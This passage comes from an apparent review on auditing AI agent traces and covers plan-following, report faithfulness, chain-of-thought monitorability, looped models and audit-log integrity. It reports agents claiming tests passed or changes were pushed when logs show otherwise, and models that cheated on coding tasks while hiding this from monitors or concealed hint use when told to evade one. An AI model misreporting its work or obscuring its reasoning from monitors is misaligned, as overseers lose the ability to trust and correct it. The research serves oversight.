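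Participants who caught a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error, but the difference is still a reason to be careful with claims about speed. A display that halves the time needed to find a known fault is useful, but if it also encourages people to stop looking sooner when they don't know of a fault, some of the time saved comes from checking less thoroughly.

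### Graphs, code and summaries

Most of these displays combine structure with summaries, colours, links or extra data. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, controlled the content more tightly, though with school mathematics problems instead of agents. They took worked solutions of four to seven steps and showed them as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Each of 125 students saw ten solutions in a single format, and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong:

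| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text. Scores were highest with the graph, but the differences in judging correctness among the interactive formats could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. The interactive formats also shared features that plain text lacked, such as colour-coded values and a summary of the problem, so the students may have benefited mainly from a clear layout. The results give little evidence that links between steps help readers much more than code does.

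That is mildly encouraging for RLM logs, but a few lines of simplified arithmetic are far easier to read than a program that makes hundreds of model calls. The test also gives little evidence about false alarms, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. Someone who called every solution wrong would have been right about 90% of them, though without identifying the faulty steps.

Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers who regularly used coding agents. The interviewees doubted agents' summaries of their own work, because existing traces often described what an agent claimed to have done without evidence that it had. They preferred to see observable actions and their results, so Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace's display from recorded events, such as file edits and commands.

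The interviewees would presumably have similar doubts about the model-written descriptions and merged results in ROMA's tree, which are the parts a hurried reader is most likely to look at. But people don't always act on such doubts. In one VibeTrace case study, a user looked at three failed steps and then opened the end-of-run summary, which explained the cause and recommended a fix.

These experiments varied how people saw the runs of ordinary agents, some of which could start subagents. None compared agents that recurse in different ways. Yan and colleagues built their structured display from OpenCode's existing records, without making the agent split tasks by a fixed scheme. Someone could build a similar viewer for an RLM's log, with a card for each piece of code and the calls it made. If people did as well with it as with a ROMA tree, the advantage would come from the viewer rather than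 explicit recursion.

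## Whether recorded plans and reasons match what agents do

A trace can hold three accounts of the same piece of work. The model writes a plan beforehand and a summary afterwards, and the scaffold logs the actions in between. Suppose one of ROMA's Executors has to process a batch of ten annual reports from energy companies, and the record contains these entries:

| Entry | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
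| Plan | Planner | "Read all ten reports, find each company's price rise and return the average." |
| Actions | Scaffold | Ten attempts to open a file, of which eight succeeded and two returned an error |
| Summary | Executor | "I reviewed all ten reports. The average rise was 4.3%." |

The log shows that two of the ten files never opened, so the model either averaged only eight figures or invented the other two. Someone who reads only the plan and the summary would miss this, because they agree with each other.

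Similar cases occur in practice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared plans, logs and final messages from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the code, but its last logged command only checked their status. A reader can catch such errors because the scaffold, not the model, wrote the log.

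### Plans that nothing enforces

In many coding agents, the scaffold puts a plan in the prompt but doesn't enforce it, and the model chooses one action at a time. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models to see how closely the agent followed such a plan. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), fix the code (patching) and test the fix (validation). A program labelled each action with its phase, and its labels matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions.

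Liu and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order compliance is the largest share of planned phases that first occurred in the planned order.
- Phase fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were in either the plan or the run.

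The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that goes straight from navigation to patching and then stops gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.63. An agent that completes every step of the plan but reproduces the bug before navigating gets 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.91.

Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order, but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. The other three models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) often skipped reproduction.

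Liu and colleagues then varied the plan. With no plan, Devstral-small still mostly worked in the standard order, and GPT-5 mini followed part of that order. When the plan left out only reproduction, both models still wrote reproduction tests in some runs, though less consistently than with no plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small usually kept to the standard order. The models had apparently learned a way of working in training, and the plan only partly changed it. A run that matches its plan is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, which requires that the plan produced the behaviour.

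All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, and leaving out one phase could do more harm than removing the plan entirely. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because, without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 bugs. Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

Models don't reliably follow plans they write themselves either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if every step it could assess happened in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, agents followed 22% to 27% of their plans on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 28% to 45% on Mind2Web (web browsing) and 12% to 25%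 on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs). They did better on WebArena, another web test, though the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for it.

On ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But for two of the three models, the drop was steeper than it would have been if every step had the same independent risk of being missed.

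These percentages are rough, because people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, which gives an agreement score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance. The checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. Deciding whether a dozen actions carry out a plan written in prose is much harder than recognising an action as a test.

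Even so, a written plan makes some checks possible. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (short for Goal-Plan-Action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used separate AI judges to assess the quality of the plan, whether the agent followed it, and four other aspects of a run. On 59 traces from a research agent, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked. The best single judge, which had to check for every kind of error at once, found 154. Annotators linked 65 of the errors to a failure to follow the plan and 14 to a bad plan.

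Six judges have more chances to flag an error than one, and many of their flags didn't match an error the annotators had marked. Precision was 52% for the plan-following judge and 37% for the plan-quality judge, though Jia and colleagues found that some apparent false positives were real errors the annotators had missed. They had to drop both judges for two other agents because the traces contained no explicit plan. Most RLM runs would also lack one, unless someone had prompted the model to write it.

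### What final reports contain

An agent's final message gives very little information about how the agent did the work. In the 5,851 coding sessions, the final message mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. When a model tried to infer the types of action the agent had taken from that message alone, its average F1 score was about 20%.

The first figure mostly shows that reports are short. The study linked each claim to at most one action, so a claim such as "I updated the configuration files" would count as one even if it described ten edits. A typical session had four claims and 59 actions, so a typical report couldn't have scored above 7%. The unsupported claims are more worrying than the brevity. Several that the study describes were about outcomes, such as passing tests, and the log contained no action that could have established them.

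*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from how the study measured resemblance, so it is weaker evidence that reports hide departures than it may seem. The study used the longest sequence of action types that two records share in the same order. If the log contains the entire plan in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more than the log, whatever the agent writes. The study controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect.

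### When the scaffold has to run the plan

ROMA avoids some of these problems because its program starts every subtask in the Planner's list, each one after the subtasks it depends on. The model can't skip a subtask or start it too early.

Oota and colleagues tested programs that enforce plans in this way. In the one closest to ROMA, a coordinating model splits the task into subgoals, passes them to workers and merges their results. The program fixed the order, so it didn't need checking. But agents finished every part of the plan in only 30% to 41% of the ALFWorld tasks, because the number of steps was limited. On average, they completed 79% to 85% of the parts.

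An agent could complete a task without finishing its plan. With this program, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of the ALFWorld tasks but only 37% of the plans. If both figures describe the same runs, it succeeded in at least 47% of the tasks without finishing the plan. Judging a plan by how sensible it looks also reveals little about whether it will work. When an AI judge scored ALFWorld plans without seeing the run, the correlation between its scores and success was never above 0.18.

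The program also can't enforce what happens inside a node. It can start an Executor on "read all ten reports", but it can't make the model read them. In the example above, ROMA's tree would show a completed node in the right place, and only the node's tool log would show that two reports were skipped. The model can still depart from the plan within a node, but probably by less, since a single subtask leaves less room to do so than a long plan. The reader also has only ten file requests to check.

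Code can make the record match what the agent does more closely by putting each piece of text directly into the prompt, as λ-RLM and the RLM loop in the earlier example do. The log then shows that the model received every report, though not that it read them carefully.

A subtask can also fail because of what the parent left out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well models build AI agents. In one setup, a parent model passed the coding to a sub-agent that received only what the parent wrote in each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the parent had a detail the sub-agent needed, such as the name of a field, but never passed it on. On compliance-review tasks, these builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The sub-agent may have followed its instructions perfectly, so to find the fault, a reader has to know what information the parent had as well as what it wrote.

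### What merging leaves out

Information can also be lost when results are merged back up the tree. *ROMA* states that aggregation "may omit critical evidence or over-compress intermediate results", especially when search results are noisy or conflicting. The paper describes the merged result as a verified summary, but the Aggregator that writes the summary also verifies it.

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, measured this kind of loss in teams of agents. They planted a tracer in one agent's material, a unique string such as the name of a data source, that the agents should have passed on word for word. With GPT-4.1 mini, the tracer got 78% of the way through teams arranged as branching trees, on average, but only 50% of the way through teams where several agents' outputs converged on one agent, as they do at ROMA's Aggregator. At each step, converging teams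 lost the tracer 1.6 to 5 times as often as teams arranged in a line, depending on the model.

In many of these losses, the tracer was in one incoming branch but not in the merged text. In Mazumder and colleagues' opening example, one agent specifies a verified software image, another specifies a different image, and a third writes a complete and valid deployment file without the verified one. The file passes every check on the outcome.

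The four models were small or fairly old, and the test counted a paraphrased tracer as lost, so stronger models might do much better. The pattern still matters for audits, because a fact found in only one branch, such as the energy company giving no figure, may be the one an auditor needs.

Merging can also hide uncertainty. A batch result of "about 4%, with two figures estimated" may become "4.1%" one level up. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this is a general weakness in how agents pass on results, because the next component receives the previous one's decision but not how close that decision was. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) similarly criticizes two methods that merge results through model-written summaries, which it calls "lossy and uncalibrated".

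Shi and colleagues propose attaching information from the model's internal state to each result. That information could make the next model more cautious, but an auditor couldn't read it. A plain field such as "figures estimated: 2" would hold less information but be more useful in an audit.

To notice a loss in the energy average, a reader would need the following:

- the batch results exactly as the Aggregator received them, along with its full prompt
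- the merged text, with a link from each claim to the result that supports it
- the tool outputs behind each batch result, since a batch summary may already have left something out
- a list of the 50 reports the task was supposed to cover, which a program could compare with the files that were opened

ROMA saves intermediate material such as plans, notes, citations and datasets in a separate store, so auditors could have access to much of it. A summary is hard to check without the tool outputs, though these may be the most tempting part to delete because they take up the most space. AI coordinators seem to need such evidence too. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents sent their coordinator a progress summary, a request and supporting tool observations. Removing the observations reduced the success rate more than removing either the summary or the request.

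### Written reasoning inside a node

A tool log shows which files the model opened, but not why it counted a missing figure as zero. The reader depends on the model's written reasoning for that, and the record may not include it. Only 11.5% of the 5,851 coding sessions contained any separate reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the log held summaries instead of the original reasoning.

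Even a full record of the reasoning may leave out what caused an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, an auditor would have read an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint that led to it.

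Reasoning can be incomplete and still reveal misconduct, so researchers measure monitorability separately from faithfulness. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. But after heavy training with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model still cheated and no longer wrote about it openly.

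*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but a harder task may force it to work through the steps in text, where a monitor can see them.

Splitting tasks into very small nodes may make agents harder to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. A model that only has to find one number in one report may write almost no reasoning, and a model that repeats its computation inside the network may need even less text. But the result of a small task usually has fewer possible explanations, and a reader can often check it directly.

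An older experiment suggests that splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. To measure faithfulness, they tested whether the answer changed when they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and whether misleading cues in the prompt affected the answer. Reasoning was most faithful when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, though its answers were less accurate than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

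The models in that experiment predate those trained to reason at length before answering, and none of the 2025 studies above repeated the comparison. Some later work supports the idea behind it. Yang and colleagues showed that a model in a fresh context can't copy an intermediate value left over from earlier work. The *AppSci-Bench* results show a drawback of separate contexts, since a detail can get lost whenever a parent has to write out the information another context needs. An RLM's sub-calls should have both the benefit and the drawback.

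### Departures from the plan as evidence

A plan can help an auditor even if the agent didn't follow it. Suppose the plan was to get approval and then send an email, but the log shows that the email was sent and has no record of approval. The auditor can see which step is missing, and the plan is evidence that the model had identified approval as necessary. This works only if the scaffold saved the plan before the email was sent and kept the original if the model revised it.

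Departures from the plan are much less useful as a general warning sign because they are so common. In the coding sessions, agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Later changes are an imperfect sign of error, since developers also rewrite code that works, but the result doesn't support treating every departure as suspicious.

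Liu and colleagues tested four models, and for only two of them did successful runs follow the plan significantly more closely than failed runs. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant. Some bugs were fixed only without a plan. In the cases they inspected, following the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then repeatedly try to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to monitor agents, but not training agents to maximise it.

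An auditor also has to decide which plan to compare with the log, because an agent could follow one of its plans and depart from another. In 535 of the coding sessions, the agent wrote both a structured task list and a prose plan, and the average F1 score between them was only 0.275. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plan often came later and covered the next few steps in the code.

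ROMA makes this choice easier because each split has one plan, and the program acts on it. But the program follows the plan automatically, so the tree will usually match the plan even when the run has gone badly. The important departures happen inside the nodes, where the auditor has to compare a short task description with a list of tool calls, as with any other agent.

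## Recursion inside the network

Latent recursion happens in a model's activations, so an ordinary log does not record the repeated steps. A scaffold can save plans, reports and written reasoning as text, though these can still mislead a reader.

### Looped layers and hidden inputs

Most language models are transformers, which produce text in four steps:

1. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state.
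2. The hidden states go through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's state, using the states of the tokens before it.
3. From the last layer's output, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is and selects one.
4. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again.

A looped transformer repeats all or part of step 2 before it goes on to step 3. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) defines a looped model's effective depth as the number of layers that run once, plus the number of repeated layers multiplied by the number of loops. For example, ByteDance's open model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking runs all 48 of its layers four times, so every token goes through 192 layers. With eight loops, every token would go through 384, but the model would be no larger.

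Two other designs, Coconut and CODI, change steps 3 and 4. For part of the run, the model feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of selecting a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained models that do this six times before writing an answer. Coconut starts as a model that writes its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time.

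None of these models calls itself the way an RLM does. Each loop runs the same layers again on new numbers, with no subproblem, instructions or returned answer. Even if a developer saved all the numbers, a reader would have no tasks to arrange in a tree.

### More steps in the same amount of text

Suppose a model starts with 1 and doubles it repeatedly. Each run through its layers does one doubling, and the model writes down two numbers in total:

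| Loops per written number | What the model writes | Doublings | Results that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16, 256 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 256, 65,536 | 16 | 14 |

Suppose that the model with four loops gets 9 instead of 8 in the third doubling. It then doubles the 9 and writes 18. A reader who knows that the number should be 16 can see that something went wrong, but not in which doubling. A model with one loop would have written 2, 4, 9, and the reader could see that the third doubling was wrong.

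*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that this exchange is possible for general-purpose computation, provided the number of loops isn't too large for the amount of memory the task uses. The looped transformer carries out L steps of a simulated computer for each token it writes, which divides the length of the text by L. However, the proof specifies the model's weights directly and assumes that the model's memory already holds the right data, so it doesn't show that a model would learn to do this through training. Zhou and Lu conjecture that learning may be difficult with many loops, because ordinary training gives feedback only on the written tokens, not on the steps between them.

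### Opaque serial depth

Researchers use opaque serial depth to measure how much reasoning could be hidden in a design. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text, where each step depends on the one before. In the doubling example with four loops, the depth is four doublings, no matter how many numbers the model then writes. A thousand unrelated doublings done in parallel would have a depth of one.

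In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than the stack of layers unless the model writes a token and feeds it back into the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues from this limit that models have to think out loud on some tasks. Looping raises the limit in proportion to the number of loops, at least in designs like Zhou and Lu's, where each loop reads only what earlier tokens produced in the same loop. Coconut's limit also rises with the number of hidden inputs, since each one adds another pass through all the layers.

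Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the measure depends on what counts as readable. They studied DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. The input to each revision is the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position.

If nobody can read these intermediate states, the opaque serial depth is up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If people can read them, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which cuts the depth to about a third. All these figures are upper limits on what the design allows and don't measure how much hidden reasoning the model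 does.

### Whether loops make models harder to monitor

This became a practical question in September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used loops in part of its architecture. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

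Astra did prove harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour. But this doesn't show that the loops were responsible, because a more capable model may need to write less anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports both explanations. It found that models reason better without written steps if they have a certain kind of architecture, but also if they are better at predicting text. OpenAI calls the ability to reason without written steps an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

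A cleaner test is to change the number of loops in a single model. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did this with two Ouro models, using four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged using the added information. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the model to conceal that it had used the information, and one version included a warning that a monitor would be checking.

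The monitorability score adjusts for how often a model gets the answer right without help. Suppose a model solves a question in two of four runs without the guess and in all four with it. At least half of its successes with the guess must then be due to the guess. If its reasoning acknowledges the guess in one of the four runs with it, the score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. One more acknowledgement would raise the score to 100%, so scores for single questions are very rough, and only averages across questions mean much.

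For the smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scores fell on three of the tasks when the prompt told it to hide the guess:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on these tasks also tended to fall when the prompt mentioned a monitor. Scores on the other five tasks did not fall consistently. Across both models and both stress tests, changes in score did not correlate significantly with changes in reasoning length or accuracy. The extra loops therefore don't seem to have lowered the scores just by making the models write less or perform worse.

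In one example of this decline, the model had to solve a logic puzzle by matching five students with five chapter titles. The prompt included an instruction to aim for the user's guess without letting the monitor notice. With four loops, the model mentioned the guess 22 times in its reasoning and asked how to reach that answer without relying on the guess. With six loops, it mentioned the guess six times, mostly to check its own work. With eight loops, it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess.

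The decline appeared when the prompt asked for concealment, so it may not occur when a model has no incentive to hide anything. Ouro normally uses four loops, and a model designed for eight might behave differently. Wang and colleagues cite one other direct test, a September 2026 forum post by Kuhn, evhu and Westover, which found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary reasoning models in one setting. Both tests suggest that greater recurrent depth can reduce monitorability under some conditions, but neither establishes a general decline.

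The number of loops may matter more than whether a model loops at all. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the added information, Nanbeige scored 78.8% on average and the others between 66.2% and 79.3%. The models differed in training as well as architecture, so this is weaker evidence than the Ouro experiment. Nanbeige's effective depth is also only 44 layers, fewer than the larger Ouro model has in a single loop, which may be too few for the effect to appear.

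### Decoding the hidden steps

Hidden steps would be less of a problem for inspectors if software could translate them into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from the middle of the computation and calculates which tokens the model would most likely have written at that point.

Translating hidden states into tokens works surprisingly well on simple arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked a Coconut model how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The model answered 70 without writing out its steps. But the most likely tokens for its hidden states included 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, the order a person might follow to do the sum.

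They searched for such sequences in Coconut and CODI models built on two small language models. When a model's answer was correct, the search found all the steps of a known solution in up to 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. It found them less often when the answer was wrong.

The search requires a known solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't. It proposes a step that a hidden state might represent, then changes the question and checks whether the decoded tokens change as expected. For instance, if the state represents 3 × 10, changing the number of crosswords from three to four should change the decoded 30 to 40. The method found a verified sequence of steps for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. That is a serious drawback for failure attribution, which has to explain wrong answers, though a failure to decode anything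 could at least serve as a warning.

The models had also learned from worked solutions, which probably made their hidden states more likely to follow the same steps. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct might develop steps that are much harder to recognise.

Decoded steps may also have no effect on the answer. On two tests of logical reasoning, the Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answers when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all six hidden inputs, so any reasoning decoded from those inputs would have explained the answers poorly. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to reach a stable answer.

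#### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

Engels and colleagues had more success with a larger model. They restricted the numbers DiffusionGemma carries from one revision to the next so that, at each position, these could represent only tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it apparently didn't need the information they had removed. In ordinary conversations, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched the final text at or near the same position, or were similar in meaning to it. Most of the intermediate states are therefore readable drafts of the final text.

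Someone can read the drafts without understanding how the model got from one to the next, since any token can influence any other in the block. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. Its early drafts gave the answer 9. As the reasoning developed further down, the model changed the 9 to 8. Someone who saw only the final text would think the answer had come first.

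Sometimes the final text omits a necessary step. Another prompt asked for a sequence in which each number depended on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A log of the finished output would be missing the 3 that appears in the drafts.

On a set of monitorability tests, a reader of the final text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in blocks, turning each into readable text before starting the next. Engels and colleagues warn that the results depend on DiffusionGemma's particular design and training, which push its intermediate states towards ordinary tokens.

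#### Probing for one kind of behaviour

A monitor may only need to detect a particular behaviour, which a probe can sometimes do without reconstructing the model's reasoning. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from a model's activations.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared probes with monitors that read text. They added the correct answer to questions as a hint and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. All the models came from the same small language model with one billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning, and others reasoned in hidden states.

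In arithmetic, written reasoning was useful because it often contradicted answers that the hint had changed. The answer disagreed with the last calculation 79% of the time when the hint had changed it, and 4% of the time when it hadn't. Monitors that read text decoded with the logit lens did about as well as those that read written reasoning.

In question answering, the decoded text was mostly unreadable. A separate decoder, trained to put one model's hidden states into words, kept producing the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People". Written reasoning didn't help much either, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer to an everyday question. Probes worked best overall, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning.

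The probes were less reliable on a new set of everyday questions. Ferreira and colleagues measured accuracy with a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's score fell by 0.25, to 0.53, for one latent model and by 0.17, to 0.74, for another. For the model that wrote its reasoning, it fell by only 0.05, to 0.76. On new arithmetic problems, the scores fell only slightly for every model.

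A successful probe doesn't necessarily reveal anything about hidden reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a very small looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes gave perfect results at every loop, but so did probes that saw only the input. The probes at each loop could therefore have been detecting the leak without using any information from the loops.

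Ferreira and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem because every question they monitored contained a hint. But since the hint was always correct, it could change only answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong. A probe might therefore do well partly by detecting questions that were too hard for the model. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so it might show an auditor that a model relied on a hint, but not which of the model's hidden steps went wrong.

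### Hidden steps within a node

The ROMA paper's criticism of implicit recursion fits latent recursion better than it fits RLMs. But a scaffold with explicit recursion doesn't remove latent computation from the models it uses. A ROMA Executor, a small question at the bottom of a λ-RLM run and an RLM's sub-call all involve sending text to a model, and the log doesn't record what happens inside that model.

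Suppose an Executor reads that a company raised its prices by 12% over three years and returns "4%". ROMA's tree would store the report and the result, but the division might never be written down. A model could do this hidden division without loops. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that trained models without loops can do a hidden computation that determines their output while writing a plausible justification that doesn't mention it.

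A scaffold can still limit how far hidden reasoning extends by passing only text from one model call to the next. Each call's hidden states then end with that call, and anything the next call uses from it must be in the text. Splitting the price task into separate calls for extracting figures, converting them to annual rates and averaging them would give a reader two intermediate results to check. A model could still do unnecessary or misleading work inside each call, but the recorded results would have to be consistent with each other.

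Any agent, including ROMA and RLMs, would lose some of this advantage if its calls also passed on information from the model's internal state, as Shi and colleagues propose.

A complete text log can also let investigators study the hidden steps later. If they have the model's weights, the exact prompt and the output, they can run the same text through the model again and recover very similar activations, including those from each loop. DiffusionGemma would need a fuller log, because its drafts depend on random choices that the final text doesn't preserve. Both cases require access to the weights, which a company that rents a closed model through an online service usually doesn't have.

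## Audit in practice: standards, duties and investigations

An auditor usually works from records that someone else, often the company under audit, designed and kept. Entries or approvals may be missing, someone may have changed the records, or the company may have deleted them before anyone asked for them.

### A model of the audit record

Nian and colleagues define what a record should contain by first describing a run. A run has components (which can be agents, tools, services or people) and a sequence of steps. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a time, a context (such as whether someone had approved it) and a phase (such as a retry). It also has a responsibility chain, which leads from whatever carried out the step back to whoever originally asked for it.

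The audit record is a list of entries, each giving a partial view of one or more steps, plus whatever protects the list from alteration. Nian and colleagues propose several measures of how much of the run it captures:

- Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all.
- Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for the actions that do appear.
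- Phase coverage is the share of phases that a reader can identify from the record.
- Policy decidability is the share of rules for which the record settles whether the agent complied.
- Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions with a full responsibility chain.

Suppose an agent makes ten database queries, and an auditor needs the text of each query, the data it returned, the time and the account it used. A log that records only the times of nine queries has 90% action coverage and 25% record fidelity.

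A run counts as auditable if its record meets the organisation's thresholds for these and a few similar measures. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. Most of the measures compare the record with what really happened, which an auditor usually doesn't know, so they are easier to use for testing a logging system on known runs than for judging the log of a disputed run.

An execution tree helps most with the responsibility chain. In one of Nian and colleagues' cases, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses an add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. A tree would record that link. But the chain must also include the person who gave the instruction and the permission they had, and the root of a tree is normally just a task. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* treats permissions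 as a separate kind of information because an agent's identity doesn't show what it was allowed to do.

### Missing and altered entries

If a record contains no approval, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage doesn't distinguish between these cases, and suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of every phase.

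Explicit recursion has an advantage here because an auditor knows which log entries to expect. Every ROMA task begins with the Atomizer and every split ends with the Aggregator, so a branch with five results and no merge must come from an interrupted run or an incomplete record. λ-RLM fixes most of its model calls in advance, so an auditor can count them. An RLM allows a similar check, but someone has to read its code first. A loop over 200 reports, for example, should leave 200 calls in the log. None of these checks would catch events that the scaffold doesn't record, such as a change that a command made on another server.

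For alteration, Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Each entry is tied to the one before by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so changing an entry breaks the chain |
| 3 | Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it |

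Signatures matter because someone who controls the whole file at level 2 could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. Signing a log after an incident doesn't show whether the log was changed before it was signed. Only two of the approaches to agent safety and auditing that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records cryptographically.

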